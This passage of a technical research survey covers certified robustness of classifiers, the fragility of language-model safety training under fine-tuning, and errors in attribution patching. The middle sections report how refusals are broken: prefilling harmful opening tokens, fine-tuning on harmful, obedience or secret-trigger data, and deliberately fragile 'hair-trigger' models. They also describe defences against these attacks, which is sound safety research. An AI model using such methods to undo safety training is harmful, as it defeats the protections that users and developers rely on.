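| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 3 | 44% | 12% |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
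| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet at radius 1, LipNeXt beat the previous best Lipschitz network by 8 percentage points but still fell well short of what smoothing achieved in 2019. However, smoothing took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, whereas a Lipschitz check takes milliseconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces conventional sampling with a calculation on a locally linearized network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

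### What the radius leaves out

Each certified radius applies to one input. Under smoothing, the true radius shrinks by at most the distance the image moves, so an image 0.4 away from one with a radius of 1.16 still has a radius of at least 0.76. An image 2 away has no guarantee until someone certifies it separately. A certified accuracy of 49% therefore describes a set of test images and gives no radius for a new photograph that a user uploads. A developer may also skip certification after deployment to save time. Classifying an ImageNet photograph with 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds, but that is too few copies to certify a large radius, and the program returned no answer 12% of the time.

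A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an infinite radius everywhere. Tests account for this by counting only correct answers, but a developer usually doesn't have the correct labels for new images. Stability can even be a fault when a small edit within the certified radius changes what an image shows, because the classifier gives both versions the same label and must be wrong about at least one.

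The smoothing certificate covers only the majority vote. The base classifier may change its answer well inside the radius, so a developer who certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the base classifier to save computation has no guarantee.

The radius also depends on the network's weights. The theorem holds for any network, but fine-tuning changes p. If the old and new networks disagree on at most 5% of the noisy copies of an image, p can fall from 0.99 to as low as 0.94, which would reduce the radius from 1.16 to 0.78. Measuring that disagreement takes about as much work as certifying the new network. For a Lipschitz network, fine-tuning can change both the margin and the Lipschitz constant.

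Finally, Euclidean distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Raising every color value in a photograph by 0.05 makes it only slightly brighter, but at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, this moves the image a distance of 19.4, far beyond every radius in the table.

### Limits on every pixel

Another common measure of distance is the largest change to any single number, written ℓ∞. By this measure, the brighter photograph has moved only 0.05. Researchers often aim to certify an ℓ∞ distance of 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.031. This is hard to do with smoothing, because changing all 150,528 numbers by 0.031 adds up to a Euclidean distance of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, certifying that distance takes a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

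In February 2020, three groups examined whether a different kind of noise would do better. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) bases its proof on a classifier that depends only on the sum of the d numbers in an image. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each number typically moves this sum by about σ√d, while raising every number by t moves it by td. The two shifts are therefore about the same size when t is around σ/√d. When the top answer has 99% of the votes and the runner-up has 1%, no independent noise can certify a change of more than 7.1σ/√d to each number. Gaussian noise certifies 2.3σ/√d, so a better distribution could at most about triple the radius.

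*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise distribution, including noise correlated between pixels. If the noise certifies a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible base classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the numbers in the image. The constant in this bound is loose. For a radius of 8 steps and a lead of 50 percentage points over the runner-up, the theorem requires a typical noise level of at least 0.61 on our photograph, whereas Gaussian smoothing needs 18.

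Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, also let the noise depend on the image and proved that no smoothing method based only on p can certify useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius much above 1/√d. Useful accuracy here requires that the noise not blur together any two images that differ by at least 1 in some pixel value. Yang and colleagues call this requirement very mild, but it applies even to images that differ in a single pixel, and one pixel seldom decides what a photograph shows.

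Large photographs can tolerate more noise than small ones, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out. Averaging each 7-by-7 block of a 224-pixel image gives a 32-pixel thumbnail with one-seventh of the noise, so a σ of 3.2 falls to about 0.46. A classifier could work from this thumbnail, but it would lose the detail in the larger image.

A method can also avoid the barrier by using more information than p. Yang and colleagues mention one that takes 100 times as long, and *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling as a possible solution. The barrier doesn't apply to bound propagation, which uses the network's weights and directly handles a separate range for each pixel.

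### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most deterministic certificates are proofs about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of additions also affects the result, and it can vary with the hardware or even between runs.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that the deployed network differs mathematically from the one in the proof. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't solve this, because it would still check the theoretical network. They built test networks whose behaviour depended on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tried gave wrong results on them.

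For ordinary networks, the problem seems to be much smaller. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a Lipschitz certifier with formally verified code on three image classifiers. The false certificates Murray found had radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic, and between about 0.0004 and 0.009 in the less precise 16-bit arithmetic. Murray also searched around the certified test images at the standard radii for these models, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found no false certificates.

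The result changed when Murray assumed that an adversary had chosen the weights to make rounding errors large. The search then refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at the standard radii, although the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The true rates could be higher because the search was incomplete. An exact-arithmetic certifier can't distinguish these models from ordinary ones, so developers have more reason to worry about a network they didn't train.

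A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't fix the problem, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier instead requires a larger margin, with an allowance for rounding everywhere within the radius. It still takes milliseconds per input and loses little certified accuracy, except on CIFAR-10, where measurements in higher precision recovered most of the loss. The theory covers only simple feed-forward networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes the more direct approach of verifying the program that runs the network, usually written in C.

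Smoothing is less exposed because it estimates p by running the deployed program. But its theorem still assumes perfectly Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

### When the data change

A photograph taken in fog differs from every test image by more than a small alteration. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) tested certified classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five levels of severity. Certified robustness dropped on some groups of corruptions. Classifiers trained for robustness without certificates stayed accurate on every group, so hard images don't fully explain the drop. The theorem still holds for such images, and the program can certify each one separately, but the radius may be small or the answer wrong.

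It is also possible to certify average accuracy over a whole family of shifts. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the old inputs must move to match the new ones. Unlike KL divergence, this distance can stay finite when the new inputs never occur in the old data. The classifier adds random noise to each input and answers once, without a vote. If the noise is Gaussian and the Wasserstein distance is ε, average accuracy falls by at most

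erf(ε/(2√2σ)),

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of the normal curve's cumulative probability. The formula gives the total variation distance between two Gaussian noise distributions whose centres are ε apart. It also works for an average distance because the curve flattens as ε grows, so an uneven shift can't do more damage than an even one.

Suppose accuracy is 90% on the original data. If the average shift is a quarter of σ, the guaranteed accuracy is 80%. It drops to 52% for a shift of σ and to 22% for a shift of 2σ.

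Distance can also be measured in units other than pixel values. For changes in colour balance, Kumar and colleagues measure how much the red, green and blue intensities are scaled, so a small distance can mean a large change in the pixels. One classifier uses a single colour channel, picked at random and rescaled to a maximum of 1. The rescaling cancels any change in colour balance, so the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.1% however large the change. The certificate takes about 25 seconds to compute for the whole dataset, but it guarantees only average accuracy, not the result for any individual image.

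Someone must choose the kind of shift in advance, and Kumar and colleagues leave harder kinds, such as changes in weather and users' preferences, to future work. The theorem also assumes that the correct label stays the same when the input changes. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), which derives a similar guarantee from a Lipschitz constant, assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers doesn't change. Without this assumption, the bound needs an extra term that nobody can estimate from unlabelled data. A spam filter could receive the same messages as before and still become less accurate because its users now want some of them.

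### Certificates for text

Words are discrete, so certificates for language models count edits. One method hides each word with probability β and takes a majority vote over many partly hidden copies. If someone replaces r words, votes can change only on copies where at least one of those words is visible. All r are hidden with probability β^r, so an answer's share of the votes can fall by at most 1 − β^r. An answer that starts with 99% of the votes keeps its majority as long as β^r is above 0.51.

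| Share of words hidden | Replaced words the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 1 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 99% | 66 |

The last row is rarely achievable, because the model would have to produce the same answer 99% of the time when given only about one word in a hundred.

This method handles insertions badly. One new word at the start shifts every later word by one place, which can count as replacing the whole text. Deleting words at random avoids this problem. If the deletions remove every inserted word, what remains looks like a randomly shortened copy of the original. When 90% of words are deleted and the winning label gets 99% of the votes, the certificate covers six insertions. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the deletion rate to each text instead of using one fixed rate.

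Other certificates cover different sets of edits. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods based on synonym substitution, which can allow changes throughout a text, but only if words are replaced with others of similar meaning. It also describes a 2023 defence against adding text to a harmful request. The defence deletes tokens from the prompt and runs a detector on the shortened versions. If one of these is the original request and the detector flags it, the added text can't hide it. The certified length of added text can therefore be very large, and the certified accuracy is close to the detector's ordinary accuracy on the original requests. However, checking more versions also raises the risk of flagging a harmless prompt. Another 2023 defence randomly alters characters in the prompt, but it provides no certificate for individual inputs.

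All the voting methods run the model many times for each prompt, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. *CluCERT* (2025) tries to reduce the compute and enlarge the radius by filtering the prompt and grouping similar altered copies. Its radius applies to the filtered prompt, so the guarantee also depends on the filter.

Most of these certificates cover a choice between fixed labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", not the content of a free-form answer. They also cover only small edits. A limit of six words covers a few typing errors in a prompt, but an ordinary user who rephrases or translates a request can replace nearly every word and still ask for the same thing.

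## Does safety training survive later fine-tuning if the changes are small?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning the model afterwards for another purpose, such as summarizing conversations, can weaken those refusals even when the changes are small. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused almost every harmful request and fine-tuned them on just 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose to as much as 85.7%. In a parallel test, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Yet a good geometric argument suggests that a small, unrelated update should do no harm.

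### The reassuring argument

Let Δ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and let the damage be the fall in the average log-probability of safe responses. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume that the safety-trained model already gives safe responses exactly the ideal probabilities. The damage then equals the KL divergence from the old model to the new one on safety-related prompts. For small changes,

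damage ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. To build F, take the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the weights, multiply every pair of its entries, and average the results over the model's responses. KL divergence and its slope are both zero before fine-tuning starts, so this curvature term comes first. The error grows with the cube of the size of Δ.

A step of length s in weight space along an eigenvector of F does damage of λs²/2, where λ is the eigenvalue. If a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero, only movement in those few directions does much damage. Measurements support this pattern. Guo and colleagues computed the 64 largest eigenvalues in each part of a model. The largest made up 49% of the total for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. In an earlier experiment, Wei and colleagues found that removing a particular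 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect.

If fine-tuning for an unrelated task moved a model's n weights in a random direction, on average only d/n of the step's squared length would lie in any given set of d directions. With 3 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in 3 million. Springer and colleagues prove a version of this result but reject its premises, because real updates follow the gradient of a particular dataset rather than a random direction, and F changes as the weights move.

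### Defences built on this picture

Null-space projection removes the part of an update that would affect safety. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply it to LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They run harmful prompts through the model, record the inputs to each layer, and build a matrix P that maps those inputs to zero. The trained matrices receive only what passes through P. If P maps the recorded inputs exactly to zero, training can't change the network's output on those prompts, however long it continues.

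The guarantee covers the recorded prompts, and it extends to a new harmful prompt only if that prompt's inputs to each layer are linear combinations of the recorded ones. Exact cancellation may also leave no directions to train. A layer with 4,096 inputs has at most 4,096 independent directions, and a few hundred prompts contain more tokens than that, so the recorded data may span every direction. A developer may then have to ignore the weaker directions, which makes the guarantee approximate.

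When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tasks, the method still kept average harmfulness to 2.40%, compared with 8.13% for the best earlier defence, and accuracy on the tasks was slightly higher. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses projection for the opposite purpose, to protect general abilities during safety training.

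A Fisher penalty is a softer version of the same idea. It adds a multiple of ΔᵀFΔ to the fine-tuning loss, so moving in a sensitive direction lowers the total loss only if it reduces the task loss by more than it increases the penalty.

Gradient filtering changes the training data instead. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats examples with large gradients as dangerous because they may push a model back towards its behaviour before safety training. But filtering out examples that conflict with safety is not enough. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on the examples that conflicted most, on those that conflicted least, and on random ones, and all three choices broke safety to a similar degree.

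### How a harmless first step can lead to harm

Springer and colleagues argue that a path can start at right angles to every sensitive direction and still bend into one. They assume three conditions about the fine-tuning gradient g:

- A few directions account for nearly all of F, and each has an eigenvalue of at least λ.
- At the start, g has almost no component in those directions.
- As the weights move, g acquires such a component. The rate at which it does so, weighted by the square root of F, is at least γ.

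A model with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x + cxy and the safety loss λy²/2, and start with both weights at zero. The slope of the fine-tuning loss is −1 in x and 0 in y, so the first step changes only x. Once x is positive, the slope in y is cx, and training pushes y below zero. If t is the training time, with very small steps, then x ≈ t and y ≈ −ct²/2. The safety loss is therefore about

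λc²t⁴/8.

With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the damage is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. A straight-line prediction from the first step would be zero damage at any time.

The general argument rests on two theorems. By the first, the damage is at least half the squared movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by F, minus an error that grows with the cube of the total movement. By the second, that weighted movement is at least γt²/2, minus a term proportional to t for any initial overlap and an error of order t³. Squaring γt²/2 and halving the result gives the fourth-power law, γ²t⁴/8. In the example, γ = c√λ = 1, which gives the same 0.125t⁴.

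If the gradient does overlap with a sensitive direction at the start, damage grows with the square of time and appears sooner. An initial push of 0.05 along y would cause damage of 0.125t², which is more than the bending causes before t = 1.

### Is the damage inevitable?

The mathematics supports a weaker claim than Springer and colleagues' description of the damage as "structurally inevitable" under their conditions. The fourth-power law is itself a local result, derived from an expansion for short training times, and the theorem establishes that such a period exists without giving its length. The cubic error is also a problem, because t³ is larger than t⁴ when t is small. If the error were as large as t³ and the main term were 0.125t⁴, the lower bound on the damage would be negative until t = 8.

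This gap matters because the region of low safety loss can bend too. If the fine-tuning loss stays the same but the safety loss is λ(y + cx²/2)²/2, then F is the same at the start and all three conditions hold with the same γ. This safety loss is a valid KL divergence, for example between two normal distributions with variance 1/λ. The table shows the damage at t = 2 with ordinary fine-tuning and with a projection that holds y at zero.

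| Safety loss | Ordinary fine-tuning | y held at zero |
|---|---|---|
| λy²/2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| λ(y + cx²/2)²/2 | 0.0002 | 2.0 |

With the second safety loss, ordinary fine-tuning happens to follow the curve where that loss is zero, and the projection forces it off that curve. Measuring F and g at the starting point cannot distinguish the two cases. An appendix by Springer and colleagues allows the sensitive directions to rotate, and the result then also requires γ to exceed a constant that reflects the rotation.

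The theorem also describes fine-tuning with no defence. If a program removes the part of every step that lies in the original sensitive directions, the weights never move in those directions, and any damage must come from the rotation of the sensitive directions or from higher-order terms. A Fisher penalty equal to the first safety loss would likewise cut the damage in the first row from 2 to about 0.0002. In the second row it would raise the damage from 0.0002 to about 2 because, like the projection, it holds y close to zero. Springer and colleagues are right that a defence may need to update its estimate of the sensitive directions during training. How often it would need to do so depends on how fast those directions rotate, which they did not measure.

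### What the experiments found

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by changing all the weights. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the models' answers to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
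| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

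The selected instructions look harmless, but earlier researchers had picked them because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Harmless data can damage safety, as the mathematics problems did in Qwen. But the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is not quite true, since two of the LLaMA models trained with LoRA scored 1.10, no worse than the original. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between models. Fine-tuning on conversation summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, but Gemma-1.1-7B's only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

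To test the geometric explanation, Springer and colleagues compressed each model's actual weight change by random projection, put it into the quadratic form, and called the result the overlap score. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the score separated the bad-advice and harmful datasets from the harmless ones. It did not distinguish the selected instructions from harmless data, although they raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70. Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. The researchers suggest that the compression added noise and that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which the original F doesn't capture. Developers can use the score as a warning before running a safety test, but only after fine-tuning, because calculating it requires the new weights.

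They did not measure γ, because they thought calculating it would take too much compute, and they did not track damage over time. The experiments therefore support the low-rank picture and partly support the idea of overlap, but don't test the fourth-power law.

Guo and colleagues found that safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues of F about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then multiplied the largest eigenvalue in part of the final layer by 11.2 when F was computed on refusals, compared with 1.2 when it was computed on science questions. A developer who measured F just after safety training would therefore have underestimated the later sensitivity. However, the increase may be a result of the model refusing less, rather than a cause. This version of F uses gradients on a fixed set of refusals, which are small while the model gives those refusals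 high probability and grow when it stops doing so.

### Basins and cliffs

Adding random noise to a large model's weights often has no visible effect until the noise reaches a certain size, and then the model stops working. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) call the region where the noise has no visible effect a basin. They tested knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama and Qwen, the basin for refusals was as wide as the one for general ability, while in Mistral it was much narrower. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found with 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight left safety scores unchanged in more than 90% of directions.

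The argument that small changes preserve safety should hold for random noise. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction instead, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. Fine-tuning directions fell between these two cases. Moving towards an official update of Qwen, trained on similar data, looked much like adding noise. The basin was narrower in the direction of ordinary instruction data, and ten steps on harmful examples led to a rapid loss of safety while other abilities survived.

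The floor of the basin is flat partly because the tests mark each answer only right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used likelihoods instead, the curves were smooth. A model can thus become less sure of its refusals while its score stays the same. They argue that the scoring doesn't fully explain the flatness, because the wording of answers often changed inside the basin while the answers stayed correct. A fourth-power curve is also nearly flat at first. In the two-weight example, the damage at t = 0.5 is 0.008, which is 1/256 of the damage at t = 2. A right-or-wrong test could make such a gradual curve look like an abrupt change.

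Randomized smoothing also works with noise on the weights instead of the input, and it can turn a basin into a guarantee that covers every direction. If a model with noisy weights scores p on a safety test, then after fine-tuning moves the weights a distance r, the noisy model scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the noise on each weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established a score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score drops to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.004. That distance covers all 7 billion weights together, so it is tiny. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the first step of Adam, a common training algorithm, moves each weight by about 0.00001. The total distance is then about 0.84, more than 200 times too far. The theorem is correct, but for ordinary fine-tuning it is close to vacuous.

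Wider basins would strengthen the guarantee proportionally. Chen and colleagues added noise to a 127-million-parameter model's weights throughout training, and it lost less ability in later fine-tuning than models trained in other ways. They describe the work as preliminary, and the model was far smaller than the ones people use as assistants.

### Two models that behave alike can break differently

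A safety test before fine-tuning can't reveal how fragile the refusals are. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves this using the fact that different weights can compute the same function. If the strength of a refusal is the product of two weights, a and b, then the pairs (1, 1) and (0.01, 100) both give 1, and no test of the model's answers can distinguish them. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a training step that lowers a by 0.0001·b and b by 0.0001·a reduces the first product to 0.9998 and the second to 0.

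Bakman and colleagues then deliberately trained language models to pass safety tests but fail them after one update. On a set of harmful prompts, 95.4% of the fragile Llama-3.2-3B's answers were safe before the update, and 8.5% were safe after a single step on 32 harmless instructions. The same step took the ordinary version of the model from 97.5% to 97.3%. A step on mathematics problems left 92.3% of the fragile model's answers safe. The researchers don't claim that normal training produces such extreme fragility. Their result matters most to someone who downloads a model from an untrusted source and plans to fine-tune it.

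### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training mainly changes how a response begins, which helps explain why small fine-tuning changes can have large effects. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

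Starting a response with a refusal is nearly enough to make it safe, even in a model without safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of harmful requests. The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers made its response begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead gave the safety-trained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

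Fine-tuning can therefore undo refusals by changing a few token probabilities. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first tokens. The model still seems to recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning weakens its refusals. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data, the internal signal for refusal survived, but the signal for compliance grew stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the response with a refusal halved the rate of unsafe answers.

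*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) uses gradients to explain why the effects of safety training stay so close to the start of a response. The training signal at each token is the covariance between the gradient of the token's log-probability and the response's expected harm given the tokens up to and including that one. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero. Suppose half of a model's responses begin with "Sure" and always turn out harmful, while the other half begin with "I cannot" and never do. The first token moves the expected harm from 0.5 to 0 or 1, and no later token changes it, so training on total harm provides no signal for changing anything after the first token.

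The training signal is exactly zero only if the early tokens fully determine whether the response is harmful. They usually don't, since Llama-2-7B-Chat avoided harmful content in more than half of the cases where its response started with five harmful tokens. Young also shows that the signal is weak wherever a token has little influence on harm, which fits the measurements better. Qi and colleagues add a simpler explanation. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, its own responses almost never start harmfully, so it has little chance to learn to recover from such a start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for supervised training and DPO, where late tokens stay close to the original model's predictions and receive little gradient. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety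 Learning*, also attribute the problem to a training signal that decays along the response.

### Deeper refusals and protected beginnings

One remedy is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples for this purpose. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

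| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining barely changed the model's other abilities. The supplied beginnings were all within the 100 tokens that the training covered, so the results don't show what happens after a longer harmful passage. The retrained model lost somewhat less safety than the original during harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning still broke its safety training.

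Young proposes a penalty that would encourage recovery at every position. A penalty of strength μ multiplies the odds of a recovery token by e^μ. Where the original model would recover 1% of the time, μ = 4.6 raises this to 50%. If the penalty starts at that strength but shrinks by 1% per token, it raises a 1% recovery rate at the hundredth token to only about 5%. The proposal is theoretical, and stopping halfway through an answer is not always the best response.

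To protect a model during later fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues limit how much the probabilities of the first five tokens in a response can change. Their method multiplies each token's usual gradient by 2/(1 + r^β), where r is the factor by which fine-tuning has raised that token's probability. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become 100 times as likely, its gradient shrinks to 0.02% of its usual size where β = 2, but only to 77% where β = 0.1, so the model can still learn the task from later tokens.

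| Data used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, protected beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful examples with a secret trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Performance dropped only slightly on summaries and database queries, but accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. The method suits a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, because the company controls the training code. Someone who has the weights can train without the method. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes a related defence that constrains particular tokens instead of positions. It compares a safety-trained model with its original version to find the tokens whose probabilities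 changed most on harmful questions.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the decision later by training a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The changes from training are spread across the assessment and peak near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens. Overwriting the decision could still make a reply either safer or less safe, so safety still depends heavily on a few tokens, although they now come after the assessment.

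## How far can a linear explanation of a network be trusted?

Two models can give the same answers to every safety test and still differ inside, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find which parts of a network produce a behaviour. The most direct way is to change one part and see what happens to the output, but large networks have too many parts to test this way. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Testing each activation exactly takes a separate run of the model, so a single prompt would take a month at a thousand runs a second.

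Many methods replace the network, or part of it, with a linear approximation. In a linear system, doubling a change doubles its effect, the effects of separate changes add up, and one calculation can give the effects of all the changes. The approximation is usually made around a reference point, such as the network's activations on one prompt or its trained weights. The error grows with distance from that point, as Taylor's theorem implies.

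### Slope times change

Activation patching, the exact method, uses two prompts that differ in a controlled way. For example, in the first prompt, Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives a drink to someone, so the sentence should end with "Jessica". In the second, a different person gives the drink. Researchers copy one component's activation from the second run into the first and record how much the model's score for "Jessica" changes. Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the slope of the score with respect to the component's activation by the difference in that activation between the two prompts. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all components.

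Suppose the score is a logistic function of one activation, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and patching moves x from 4 to −4. The score falls from 0.98 to 0.02, a drop of 0.96. The slope at 4 is only 0.0177, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.14. Even for a move from 4 to 3.5, the prediction is 22% too low.

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight based on how well a "key" vector from that token matches a "query" vector from the current one. If only one key changes, its token's weight is a logistic function of the match. When the weight is close to 0 or 1, the curve is nearly flat, so a linear explanation can make an important component look irrelevant.

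Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and linearizing only the later steps, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They also address cancellation between effects. If a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90 through later layers, its total effect is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this problem, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking that layer's contribution each time, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

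In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the other approximations, and the corrections reduced the number it missed. The correction for cancellation helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because different components cancel on different prompts.

Missing a component is more serious than a false alarm, which does little harm because an exact test of the top-ranked components exposes it, whereas nobody has a reason to test a component that was missed. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of the low-ranked components and calculate an upper confidence limit on the largest effect they could have missed. This limit assumes that the components' effects roughly add up and that the measurements are approximately normally distributed.

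### How large are the errors?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of the true effects, depending on the combination.

They then added the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. In the logistic example, this raises the predicted drop from 0.14 to 0.69. Splitting δ into five steps and applying the correction at each step gives 0.98, close to the true 0.96.

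| Model and task | Slope only | With curvature | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

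On Pythia's name task, the activations changed too much for a single correction, which overshot and doubled the error. The results for recalling facts are more troubling, because five steps barely reduced the error. Enough steps must eventually remove it, since adding up the slopes along the whole path from one activation to the other gives the exact effect. One possible explanation is that the score changes abruptly over a short part of the path, which widely spaced steps can miss.

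Most of the curvature comes from parts of the network outside the component being patched. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between a neuron's own curvature and that of the full network, and corrections based on the neuron alone produced errors above 750%.

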